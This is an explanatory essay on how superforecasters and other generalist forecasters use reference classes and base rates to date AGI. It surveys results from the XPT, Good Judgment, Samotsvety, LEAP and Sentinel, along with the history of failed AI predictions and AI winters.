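# Reference classes generalist forecasters use for the arrival of transformative technology

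## Reference classes, base rates and the forecasters who use them

Reference class forecasting predicts the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough. Those past cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred among them. Planners use the method to estimate what a railway will cost, and people who forecast wars or oil prices use it to get a first estimate of a probability. Some of those forecasters have also applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Because nobody has built AGI, they have to take their cases from other technologies, earlier decades of AI research and economic history. The date they arrive at depends heavily on which cases they choose.

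A wedding guest who wonders whether the couple will divorce tends to think about how they met, how they argue and whether their families get on. This is the inside view, which means forecasting from the details and causes of the case at hand. To take the outside view, the guest first sets those details aside and looks at what happened to other couples. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 40 of every 100 couples who married in that country thirty years ago have divorced. The base rate is 40%, and a guest who knows nothing else should estimate a 40% chance of divorce. But the guest may know that both partners have divorced before, and that 55 of every 100 such marriages ended in divorce. The guest may also know that both are over thirty-five, and that people who marry at that age divorce less often. The couple belongs to all of these classes, and the guest can't tell from the base rates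 alone which one to use.

A base rate can also be a speed. If 2% of surviving marriages end each year, the chance that a marriage ends within *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

where *f* is the yearly rate. Over twenty years this gives 33%. Adding up twenty lots of 2% gives 40%, which is too high, because only marriages that are still intact can end. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is false of marriages and may be false of inventions. Forecasters who start from a yearly chance of AGI need the same formula, or a version of it that lets the rate change.

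### The outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the idea to a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long other teams had taken from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that had, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but it was never used.

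A few minutes earlier, Fox had given the same optimistic estimate as everyone else. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own. His later answer gave both the chance that a project never finishes and a range of times for the projects that do. Forecasts of technology need both. Someone who looked only at finished textbooks would have said seven to ten years and missed the 40% chance of never finishing.

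Fox's survey was informal, and Kahneman calls the close match between its forecast and the outcome a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that an inside view can be nowhere near it. The forecaster starts with the base rate, then adjusts it for the particulars of the case.

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky had already explained why plans run late. They point out that a building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. With ten independent problems, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 65%. A planner who thinks through the steps one by one misses this combined risk, but the completion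 times of past buildings already reflect it.

The report proposes a five-step procedure. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive guess about the case at hand, judges how well such guesses usually predict outcomes, and then moves the guess toward the class average. The less reliable such guesses are, the further the forecaster should move this one. A publisher whose first impressions of manuscripts bear no relation to later sales should predict average sales for every book, even one that impressed him.

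Kahneman and Tversky discuss two problems that also arise in forecasting AGI. The first is how wide to make the reference class. To forecast a new novel's sales, a forecaster could use all hardcover novels, novels on the same topic, or the author's earlier books. A wide class gives plenty of data about books that may have little in common with the new one, while a narrow class contains more similar books, but the new one may fall outside their range. The second problem is that some questions seem to have no reference class. Kahneman and Tversky call these "essentially unique", and one of their examples is when someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. They write that on such questions the expert has only the details of the case to go on. The date of AGI looks like a question of this type.

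They also suggest getting around this by comparing a different quantity. The costs of two new products in different industries are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects overran their budgets can be compared, because overruns reflect how realistic planners are in general. A forecaster who cannot find past cases of AGI can still find cases where engineers predicted a date for something unprecedented, and check how far off they were.

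Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo later brought the outside view to company executives in "Delusions of Success", a 2003 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for public works. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) reports its first use on a project, a planned tram line in Edinburgh, and notes that the American Planning Association had endorsed the method the year before. Flyvbjerg thought Lovallo and Kahneman had attributed too much to honest optimism, and his 2013 comment on their article, also titled *Delusions of Success*, argues that promoters also "cook" forecasts on purpose to get ventures started. The outside view helps in either case because it relies on the outcomes of past projects and does not depend on anyone's sincerity. That matters for a technology whose builders are also raising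 money on their predictions.

### The superforecasters

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with forecasts from thousands of online volunteers. Typical questions concerned subjects such as the price of crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The organisers graded each answer by its Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened, so lower scores were better.

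Each year the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. Some experts the project consulted thought these people had been lucky and expected them to fall back toward the average. As a group they did not, and Tetlock and colleagues report that in their second year they beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review for the research group AI Impacts, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. The review also reports that in the second year random guessing would have scored 0.53 and the best superforecaster scored 0.14, where lower is better. Over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.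 Some of this advantage may come from the teams and the flattering title rather than from talent, a question that Tetlock and colleagues left for later experiments.

The project also gave a random selection of its volunteers a training module that took about an hour. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the module taught them to consider several reference classes, to average the predictions of models and experts, and to extrapolate over time when a quantity changes continuously. Trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones each year. The trainers summarized their advice in ten principles, the first of which was to use comparison classes (another name for reference classes). When they asked trained forecasters to tag each explanation with the principles behind it, only this principle was associated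 with significantly better accuracy, as Kokotajlo notes. The tags were self-reports, so the result is a correlation, and people who look up base rates may also be more careful in other ways. Still, it is the best evidence that using reference classes improves accuracy, and it came from a field where good classes are scarce. Mellers and colleagues observe that an analyst of the Syrian civil war can only compare it with earlier civil wars, which are few and unlike one another.

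Tetlock, like Kahneman, advises forecasters to start from the outside view and then adjust with the inside view. Superforecasters who turn to AGI can be expected to look for a base rate first, because that has worked for them before.

### The record over decades

The tournament's questions generally closed more than a month and less than a year after the forecasters saw them. Most forecasts of AGI look further ahead, and the evidence about accuracy at that distance is thin. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasting exercises. He concluded that he could learn little from them, because the forecasts were often too vague to score, the facts needed to check them were often hard to find, and few forecasters had attached probabilities.

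The best direct test of long-range forecasting is small. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored, in 2022, forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead and covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and thirty-four in 1997, long before anyone had identified superforecasters. Accuracy fell with distance, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the others on nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better), but specialists in border disputes had no advantage on border questions.

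Both groups of specialists also beat a benchmark that predicted the true base rate for each period, which nobody could have known in advance, so knowledge of particular countries improved forecasts over 25 years beyond what even a perfect base rate could offer. The study is weak evidence, though, because 65% of all the answers were zero and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, unlike AI. Kokotajlo similarly cautions that the tournament results are not direct evidence about long-range questions on AI, but he thinks the habits behind them are general enough to be worth copying.

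The nuclear questions also show how much a base rate depends on which cases are counted. The 1988 list had 21 entries, nearly all of them countries that might plausibly go nuclear, and three of those countries did so within 25 years, a rate of 14%. If the researchers had counted all of the world's 200 or so countries, the rate would have been 1.5%. They deliberately left out countries such as Iceland, which can be ruled out without a forecaster.

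### Three events that a forecast may date

Before choosing past cases, a forecaster has to decide what kind of event they should be examples of. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three events that people conflate when they talk about the arrival of AGI. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is in operational use when widely used products and workflows include it. Societal transformation begins when the effects appear at scale in, for example, productivity and labour markets. An AI system might do all of an accountant's work in a laboratory years before most firms use it for their accounts, and the effect might take longer still to appear in national statistics.

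Each event also has several possible thresholds. For the capability, some definitions compare the system with a typical worker and others with the best human expert in every field. For the economic effect, many forecasters use the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and some define this as a tenfold acceleration of growth. Sarma and colleagues note that computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists usually forecast the economic effect. A forecaster who says 2030 and another who says 2045 may both be right if they are forecasting different events or thresholds.

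The past cases have to match the event being forecast. Forecasting when a capability will first exist calls for past research efforts and how long they took. Forecasting when people will widely use it calls for products that already worked in a demonstration but still had to get past regulators, costs and customers' habits. Forecasting when economic growth will change calls for the histories of whole economies. Economic history is likely to give too late a date for a laboratory result, and laboratory progress is likely to give too early a date for an economic boom. The gaps between these events may be shorter than they were for older technologies, since software spreads faster than machinery and a capable enough AI system might speed up its own adoption.

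Forecasters have drawn on eight sets of past cases, which yield different dates, and they disagree about how to choose between them or combine them. Several bear mainly on when the capability will exist. One consists of earlier predictions that human-level AI was close, together with the slumps in funding and interest that followed. Another is the run of years since the 1950s in which researchers tried and failed to build such a system, from which a forecaster can estimate a yearly chance of success. A third is the record of technologists predicting breakthroughs in their own fields. Forecasters use it to estimate the error in a predicted date instead of the date itself, a change of quantity that Kahneman and Tversky advised. A fourth is the set of AI milestones that forecasters had already put dates on, some of which arrived earlier than forecast. A fifth consists of technologies whose cost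 or performance improved along a measured curve, which forecasters can continue at its past rate, a method called trend extrapolation.

Fusion power and self-driving cars are the usual examples of technologies that have taken longer than their promoters predicted, and they are relevant both to when a capability arrives and to when it is widely used. For the economic effect, forecasters look at how long earlier inventions such as electricity took to raise productivity, a delay known as the diffusion lag. They also look at growth in whole economies over decades or centuries to see how often it has sped up as much as transformative AI would require.

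## Which past cases forecasters cite when they date AGI

Since 2022, several groups of superforecasters and other generalists with strong records have published dates or probabilities for AGI. They seldom explain the numbers at length. Some name the past cases they had in mind, some name a formula, and many give only a probability. Each group set its own threshold for AGI.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

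The fullest written record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held over four months in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the results on AGI. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, whose fields included AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk in general. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. The organisers offered prizes for good rationales, the written explanations of forecasts. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, they used reciprocal scoring on the long-run questions, which rewards participants for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to work hard on questions they may not live to see answered, but it may also keep their forecasts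 close to the view they expect others to hold.

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The median answers were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
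| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Around 30 superforecasters answered, but only 12 to 15 experts, and just five of those worked on AI.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI between the dates, these medians imply that the superforecasters put it at about 0.1% up to 2030, 1.1% from then to 2050, and 2.3% after that. On the same assumption, they reach a 50% chance of AGI by about 2070, and the experts by about 2053. A forecaster who went only by the number of years in which researchers had failed to build AGI would get a falling rate, because each further failure makes success in the following year look less likely. The superforecasters' rate rises, so they seem to have expected something to build up, such as computing power or better methods.

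The organisers also asked when a single "advanced AI" system would meet four criteria. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097.

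After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters answered a survey that used a much more demanding definition of AGI: any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI transforms the world as profoundly as that would. Their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, compared with 25% for the experts. In the tournament, the superforecasters had put a higher chance than 13% on Bostrom announcing AGI by 2050. The two answers are consistent if Bostrom would accept a system as AGI for its capabilities, well before it could replace most workers. Hadshar also found a discrepancy that is harder to explain, since about 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, but only 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070, two years before that period ends. The survey didn't reward accuracy or involve discussion, so the superforecasters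 probably put less work into the 13% than into their tournament forecasts.

### The teams' arguments from past cases

Each XPT team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes these summaries at length. One team said its members disagreed because they were looking at different stretches of history. Those who expected AGI within about a decade were projecting from the models of the previous year or two. The others pointed out that the idea of AI had been around for about 75 years, and that "many optimistic predictions" had failed to allow for the difficulties.

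Forecasters have cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil both as an example of excessive optimism and as an expert worth some deference. One team listed him among people whose bold claims of imminent AGI "didn't pan out". Another cited the predictions for 2019 that he had made twenty years earlier in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as too optimistic. A third team named him alongside Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had modelled when AI training would use enough computing power to produce transformative AI. That team thought it wise to defer somewhat to both, since they had studied the question for a long time. The first team's complaint was premature, because Kurzweil's best-known date for human-level AI was 2029, though some of his forecasts about other technologies had failed by 2022.

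Several teams generalised from Kurzweil to experts in general. One wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had erred "on the side of extreme optimism", and another thought that experts in any field tend to be optimistic about how fast it will develop. A third mentioned an analysis suggesting that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was also too optimistic about technology, but conceded that past predictions had not always been too optimistic. The teams used this record mainly as a reason to discount other people's dates. Hadshar links one team's argument to specific probabilities of close to 0% for 2030, between 15% and 40% for 2050, and around 70% for 2100. The quoted passage does not explain how the team got from the general tendency to those figures, and the wide range for 2050 suggests that the tendency did little to narrow the estimate.

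A fourth comparison was with earlier machine-learning paradigms, which one team wrote had greatly expanded what computers could do before reaching their limits. If progress follows an S-shaped curve, a forecaster can't tell from the steep part where it will flatten. Another team cited the history of attacks on computer systems to argue that states, protesters and criminals would slow the development of AGI by attacking it.

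The teams also found past cases that favoured an earlier date. One observed that machine-learning research had recently reached milestones faster than expected, and that researchers had a history of setting tasks that seemed impossible and completing them within a decade or two. It concluded that a system able to pass the four tests might arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another reasoned that if language models kept improving as fast as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-3, one could pass the Turing test within a decade. The reader can follow how both teams got from past cases to a date. The arguments from failed predictions mostly give a reason to move a date later, without indicating how far.

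One team cited a probability that someone else had calculated from how long researchers have tried to build transformative AI without success. The team took it from a summary of several forecasting methods by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. This method, called semi-informative priors, gave 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, while Cotra's model gave about 50% by 2055. Karnofsky's own estimate was about 50% by 2060, so he evidently gave the count of failed years little weight. The superforecasters' survey answer of 13% by 2070 is close to what that count alone would suggest, but there is no record that they reached it that way.

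The quoted rationales may also make the deliberation look more thorough than it was. The spread of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question shrank by 42% during the tournament, which could equally mean that they persuaded one another or that they drifted toward the middle. One participant later wrote, in a comment on an essay by Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their subgroup.

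### The Good Judgment panel

Carlsmith's essay is about another group of superforecasters. Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 to Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's earlier report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The contract also covered forecasts of AGI. Twenty-one people reviewed the report, and Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts.

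The reviewers first worked alone on the report's question of whether it would be possible and financially feasible by 2070 to build an advanced system that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The system would also have to make plans and understand what it could gain by having power. The answers ran from 5% to 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%. The AI experts' median was 75% and the others' was 60%, a small gap compared with the disagreement within each group. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. After final updates in May 2023, the median was 80%.

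The panel's median forecasts for AGI in May 2023 were 12% by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. It therefore thought the advanced systems Carlsmith described were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. He notes that the two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether the difference justifies so large a gap. His question was easier to satisfy in some respects, since it required only that the system be feasible to build and that it excel at some tasks.

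The panel's 40% for 2070 is about three times the 13% that XPT superforecasters gave in their survey a few months earlier. The panel had more time to think and more chance to discuss the question, and it gave its final answers after the public had been using ChatGPT for several months. The wording of the two questions may also explain part of the difference.

Of the 21 original reviewers, 17 let Good Judgment publish their reviews. The reviews discuss the premises of Carlsmith's report, and the individual probabilities published with them cover only those premises. For AGI, Good Judgment released only the panel's medians. Readers can therefore see how widely the reviewers disagreed about Carlsmith's systems, but cannot match any reviewer's comparisons with that reviewer's date for AGI.

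### Samotsvety and the count of failed years

In September 2022, Samotsvety, a forecasting team whose members have strong records on public forecasting sites and include a few superforecasters, published a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Eleven members took part, and their individual answers on the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. Some had joined through social connections, which tilted the group toward the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. To check whether this mattered, the organiser calculated separate figures for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. These were 26% within 20 years and 77% by 2100.

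Samotsvety used nearly the same definition as the XPT survey, which was AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as cheap systems able to replace all human labour would. Samotsvety gave this a 32% chance by late 2042. A few months later, the XPT superforecasters gave it 13% by 2070. Both groups were known for accurate forecasts of other things, and the definitions are too similar to explain a gap this large. Samotsvety's members had probably spent more time on AI than a typical superforecaster. Most had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, which the group discussed section by section over several weeks, and about five had some expertise in the field. People interested in AI may also have been more likely to take part. The organiser wrote that the forecasters lacked the time to supply rationales.

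The group gave some reasons four months later, but by then it was using a different threshold. The system had to be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% of the population for general and specific knowledge, who could also consult experts. Samotsvety (2023) told its eight participants to apply this in spirit, not to the letter. On average, they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their average date for a 50% chance was 2041, with individual dates from 2034 to 2060.

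The group reported that some members still gave substantial weight to lower probabilities from semi-informative priors and from Laplace's law, a rule that estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. This is the clearest case in the public record of generalists saying that they used a formula based on past years without AGI. But the group added that it was relying more than before on direct considerations, such as how AI might progress year by year, how likely a slowdown was, and whether China and Taiwan might go to war. Members had also used current systems and watched investment grow.

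Assuming a constant chance between dates, Samotsvety's average forecasts imply about a 5% chance of AGI a year up to 2030, 3% a year to 2050 and a little over 1% a year after that. The XPT superforecasters' rate starts low and rises. Samotsvety's falling rate looks like a bet that current methods would either succeed fairly soon or stall. A count of past failures would also produce a falling rate, but 5% a year is far too high a starting point to come from decades of failure alone. Part of the later fall reflects the possibility that a catastrophe might come first, which led two members to put the chance that AGI ever arrives at only 80% to 90%.

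By October 2024, one forecaster whose notes appear in Samotsvety (2024) gave a 40% chance of superintelligence, a higher threshold than AGI, within ten years. The forecaster did not say which past cases, if any, the estimate was based on.

### Ranking AI among past technologies

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, asks its members to compare AI with past technologies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters, most of whom earned the title in the IARPA tournament, and members of the public also answer the survey.

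LEAP compares AI with past technologies on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is for a technology of the epoch, on a par with the rise of humans. Panelists divide their probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040.

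The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and again by spring 2026. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely changed from the technology of the decade (38%) to the technology of the century (43%). The share of experts choosing the technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%. Small rises in the average expected level were enough to produce these shifts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts. Across both groups, 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one and 11% fell by more than one.

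The scale gives no date for AGI, and a panelist could expect AI to be as important as electricity without expecting it to match skilled humans at most work. But the ranking affects which past cases are available. A forecaster who ranks AI as a technology of the decade has many examples to consult. Far fewer technologies compare with electricity, and only one event on Silver's scale compares with the rise of humans. Superforecasters in 2026 gave an 8.5% chance that AI would reach that highest level by 2040, where the outside view provides almost no guidance.

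In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

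Those dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree on AGI this century. For experts, the Forecasting Research Institute also gives 2039 and 2065 as the years by which 25% and 75% of the remaining probability falls. Once the chance of no agreement is included, the experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 and reach even odds in about 2057. The superforecasters also reach even odds later than 2047, though the published figures do not show how much later. Like the question about Bostrom, this one depends on people recognising AGI, which may happen some time after a system qualifies.

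Superforecasters therefore no longer date AGI later than this broad panel of experts does. In the XPT, their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts' date, and as recently as 2025 Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall. Part of the change comes from who counts as an expert, since the XPT's experts included many specialists in existential risk, while LEAP's include economists and policy researchers. But the superforecasters' own answers have also changed a lot. LEAP's figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, whereas superforecasters in the XPT gave 13% by 2070 under a somewhat broader definition. They may still have moved too slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated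 progress most.

Both groups still give much later dates than the leaders of AI companies, who predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Murphy and colleagues. In 2025 the average expert gave only a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like LEAP's scenario of rapid progress, the one closest to some of those leaders' claims, and a 28% chance that it would look most like the scenario of a near-standstill.

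### Sentinel's forecast of superintelligence

Another set of generalists forecasts dates closer to the company leaders'. Sentinel, which watches for emerging global catastrophes, recruits its forecasters from Samotsvety. Earlier in 2026 it asked five of them when AI would be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", assuming no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or the companies. Their individual medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, which makes the group's median 2031, though Sentinel first printed 2039 by mistake. The mean of the five dates is about 2036, so with so few forecasters the choice of summary matters.

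Some experts give even earlier dates. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and linked this to AI speeding up research. This inside-view argument relies on a mechanism, not on any of the sets of past cases that the XPT teams cited.

Sentinel's threshold is higher than LEAP's, since beating the best human at everything is harder than beating nine in ten professionals at most office work. Its median of 2031 is still 16 years earlier than that of LEAP's superforecasters. The assumption of no slowdown explains some of this gap, and LEAP's requirement that a majority of its panel agree may explain some too. But much of the gap must come from real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Both groups earned their reputations on other questions, and a good forecasting record evidently does not lead people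 to choose the same past cases or give them the same weight.

### How much the past cases counted

It is much easier to know which cases a forecaster considered than how far those cases moved the forecast. Carlsmith suspects that people who argue about AI mostly consider the same things but weigh them differently. He thinks successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighting, which he notes is harder to argue about than the considerations themselves. If he is right, a rationale can list every comparison its writer used and still omit the weights, which matter most.

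Forecasters have published little about how much weight they gave each reason. Samotsvety named its formulas without saying how much each member relied on them. LEAP has collected 1.7 million words of rationales, but Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' rationales averaged 92 words each, which is enough to mention electricity but leaves little room to explain how that comparison led to a probability. Any account of the weights must therefore be mostly inferred from the numbers, such as the yearly rates that the medians imply, and other mixtures of reasons could have produced the same numbers.

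The rationales that Hadshar quotes also leave out familiar comparisons such as fusion power, and the teams mention self-driving cars only as a success of recent AI. The table lists the classes that forecasters did cite and which way each moved the date. LEAP's row differs because the survey's organisers chose the comparison and put it to the panel.

| Past cases | Who cited them | Effect on the date of AGI |
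| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI, including Kurzweil's | XPT teams quoted by Hadshar | Later |
| Experts' forecasts about their own fields | XPT teams | Later |
| Earlier AI methods that improved quickly and then reached their limits | One XPT team | Later |
| Past attacks on computer systems | One XPT team | Later |
| Years of research without AGI | Some members of Samotsvety; one XPT team, through Karnofsky's summary | Later |
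| AI milestones reached sooner than expected | XPT teams | Earlier |
| Recent improvement in language models | XPT teams | Earlier |
| Past technologies ranked by their effect on society | LEAP's panel, at the request of the Forecasting Research Institute | None directly; the 2026 rankings imply a larger effect by 2040 than those of 2025 |

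## Earlier predictions of human-level AI and the slumps that followed

Some XPT teams expected AGI late because people had predicted it before and been wrong. From the 1950s on, people publicly predicted that machines as capable as humans were near, and slumps in funding and interest, known as AI winters, followed. On this reasoning, forecasters should discount today's predictions because they resemble the earlier ones that failed. The strength of the argument depends on who made the earlier predictions, what evidence they had, and how much can be inferred from a failed prediction about when AGI will arrive.

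### The founders' dates

The field took its name from a proposal that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote in 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes its central conjecture, that researchers could in principle describe any part of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture has no date, but *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses Dartmouth as one of five famous predictions. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

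Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many early predictions to their original sources. In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted an explosion of machine-led science in 1978, and in 1970 he moved his date for a machine far cleverer than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation".

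Two of the most quoted predictions are weaker examples than they look. Simon's prediction that machines would be able, "within twenty years", to do any work a man can do is usually dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant a machine that could replace people everywhere. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, and the article contained at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

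AI's founders were optimistic partly because they believed chess held the core of human intelligence, so building a program that mastered it would reveal principles that applied everywhere. Some also thought psychologists would work out within a few years how people think.

### The winters

The slumps began before the last of these dates had passed. In 1966 an advisory committee told the US government that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody was likely to soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military's research agency cut its AI funding at about the same time.

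Historians disagree about how deep this first winter was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Historians more widely agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be and had become wary of predicting when it would arrive. McCarthy said in 1977 that it needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

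The boom of the 1980s rested on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's decision rules to a narrow task. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. In response, American firms formed a research consortium and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then shrank as many companies failed to deliver on their promises. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, at which senior AI scientists warned of such a slump and urged their colleagues not to oversell.

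Muehlhauser doubts that this second boom had much to do with human-level AI. He finds the evidence mixed, but investors and journalists were mostly excited about commercial software for narrow jobs. The predictions he examined include only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and none relied on expert systems. A forecaster who counts two rounds of failed predictions of human-level AI is therefore probably counting one too many. The second winter is better evidence of how investors react when AI products disappoint.

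### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's date when a source combined several opinions. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or a superhuman system, he used that date unchanged.

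Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that people tend to place AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. They also rejected a popular theory that predictors expect AI just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

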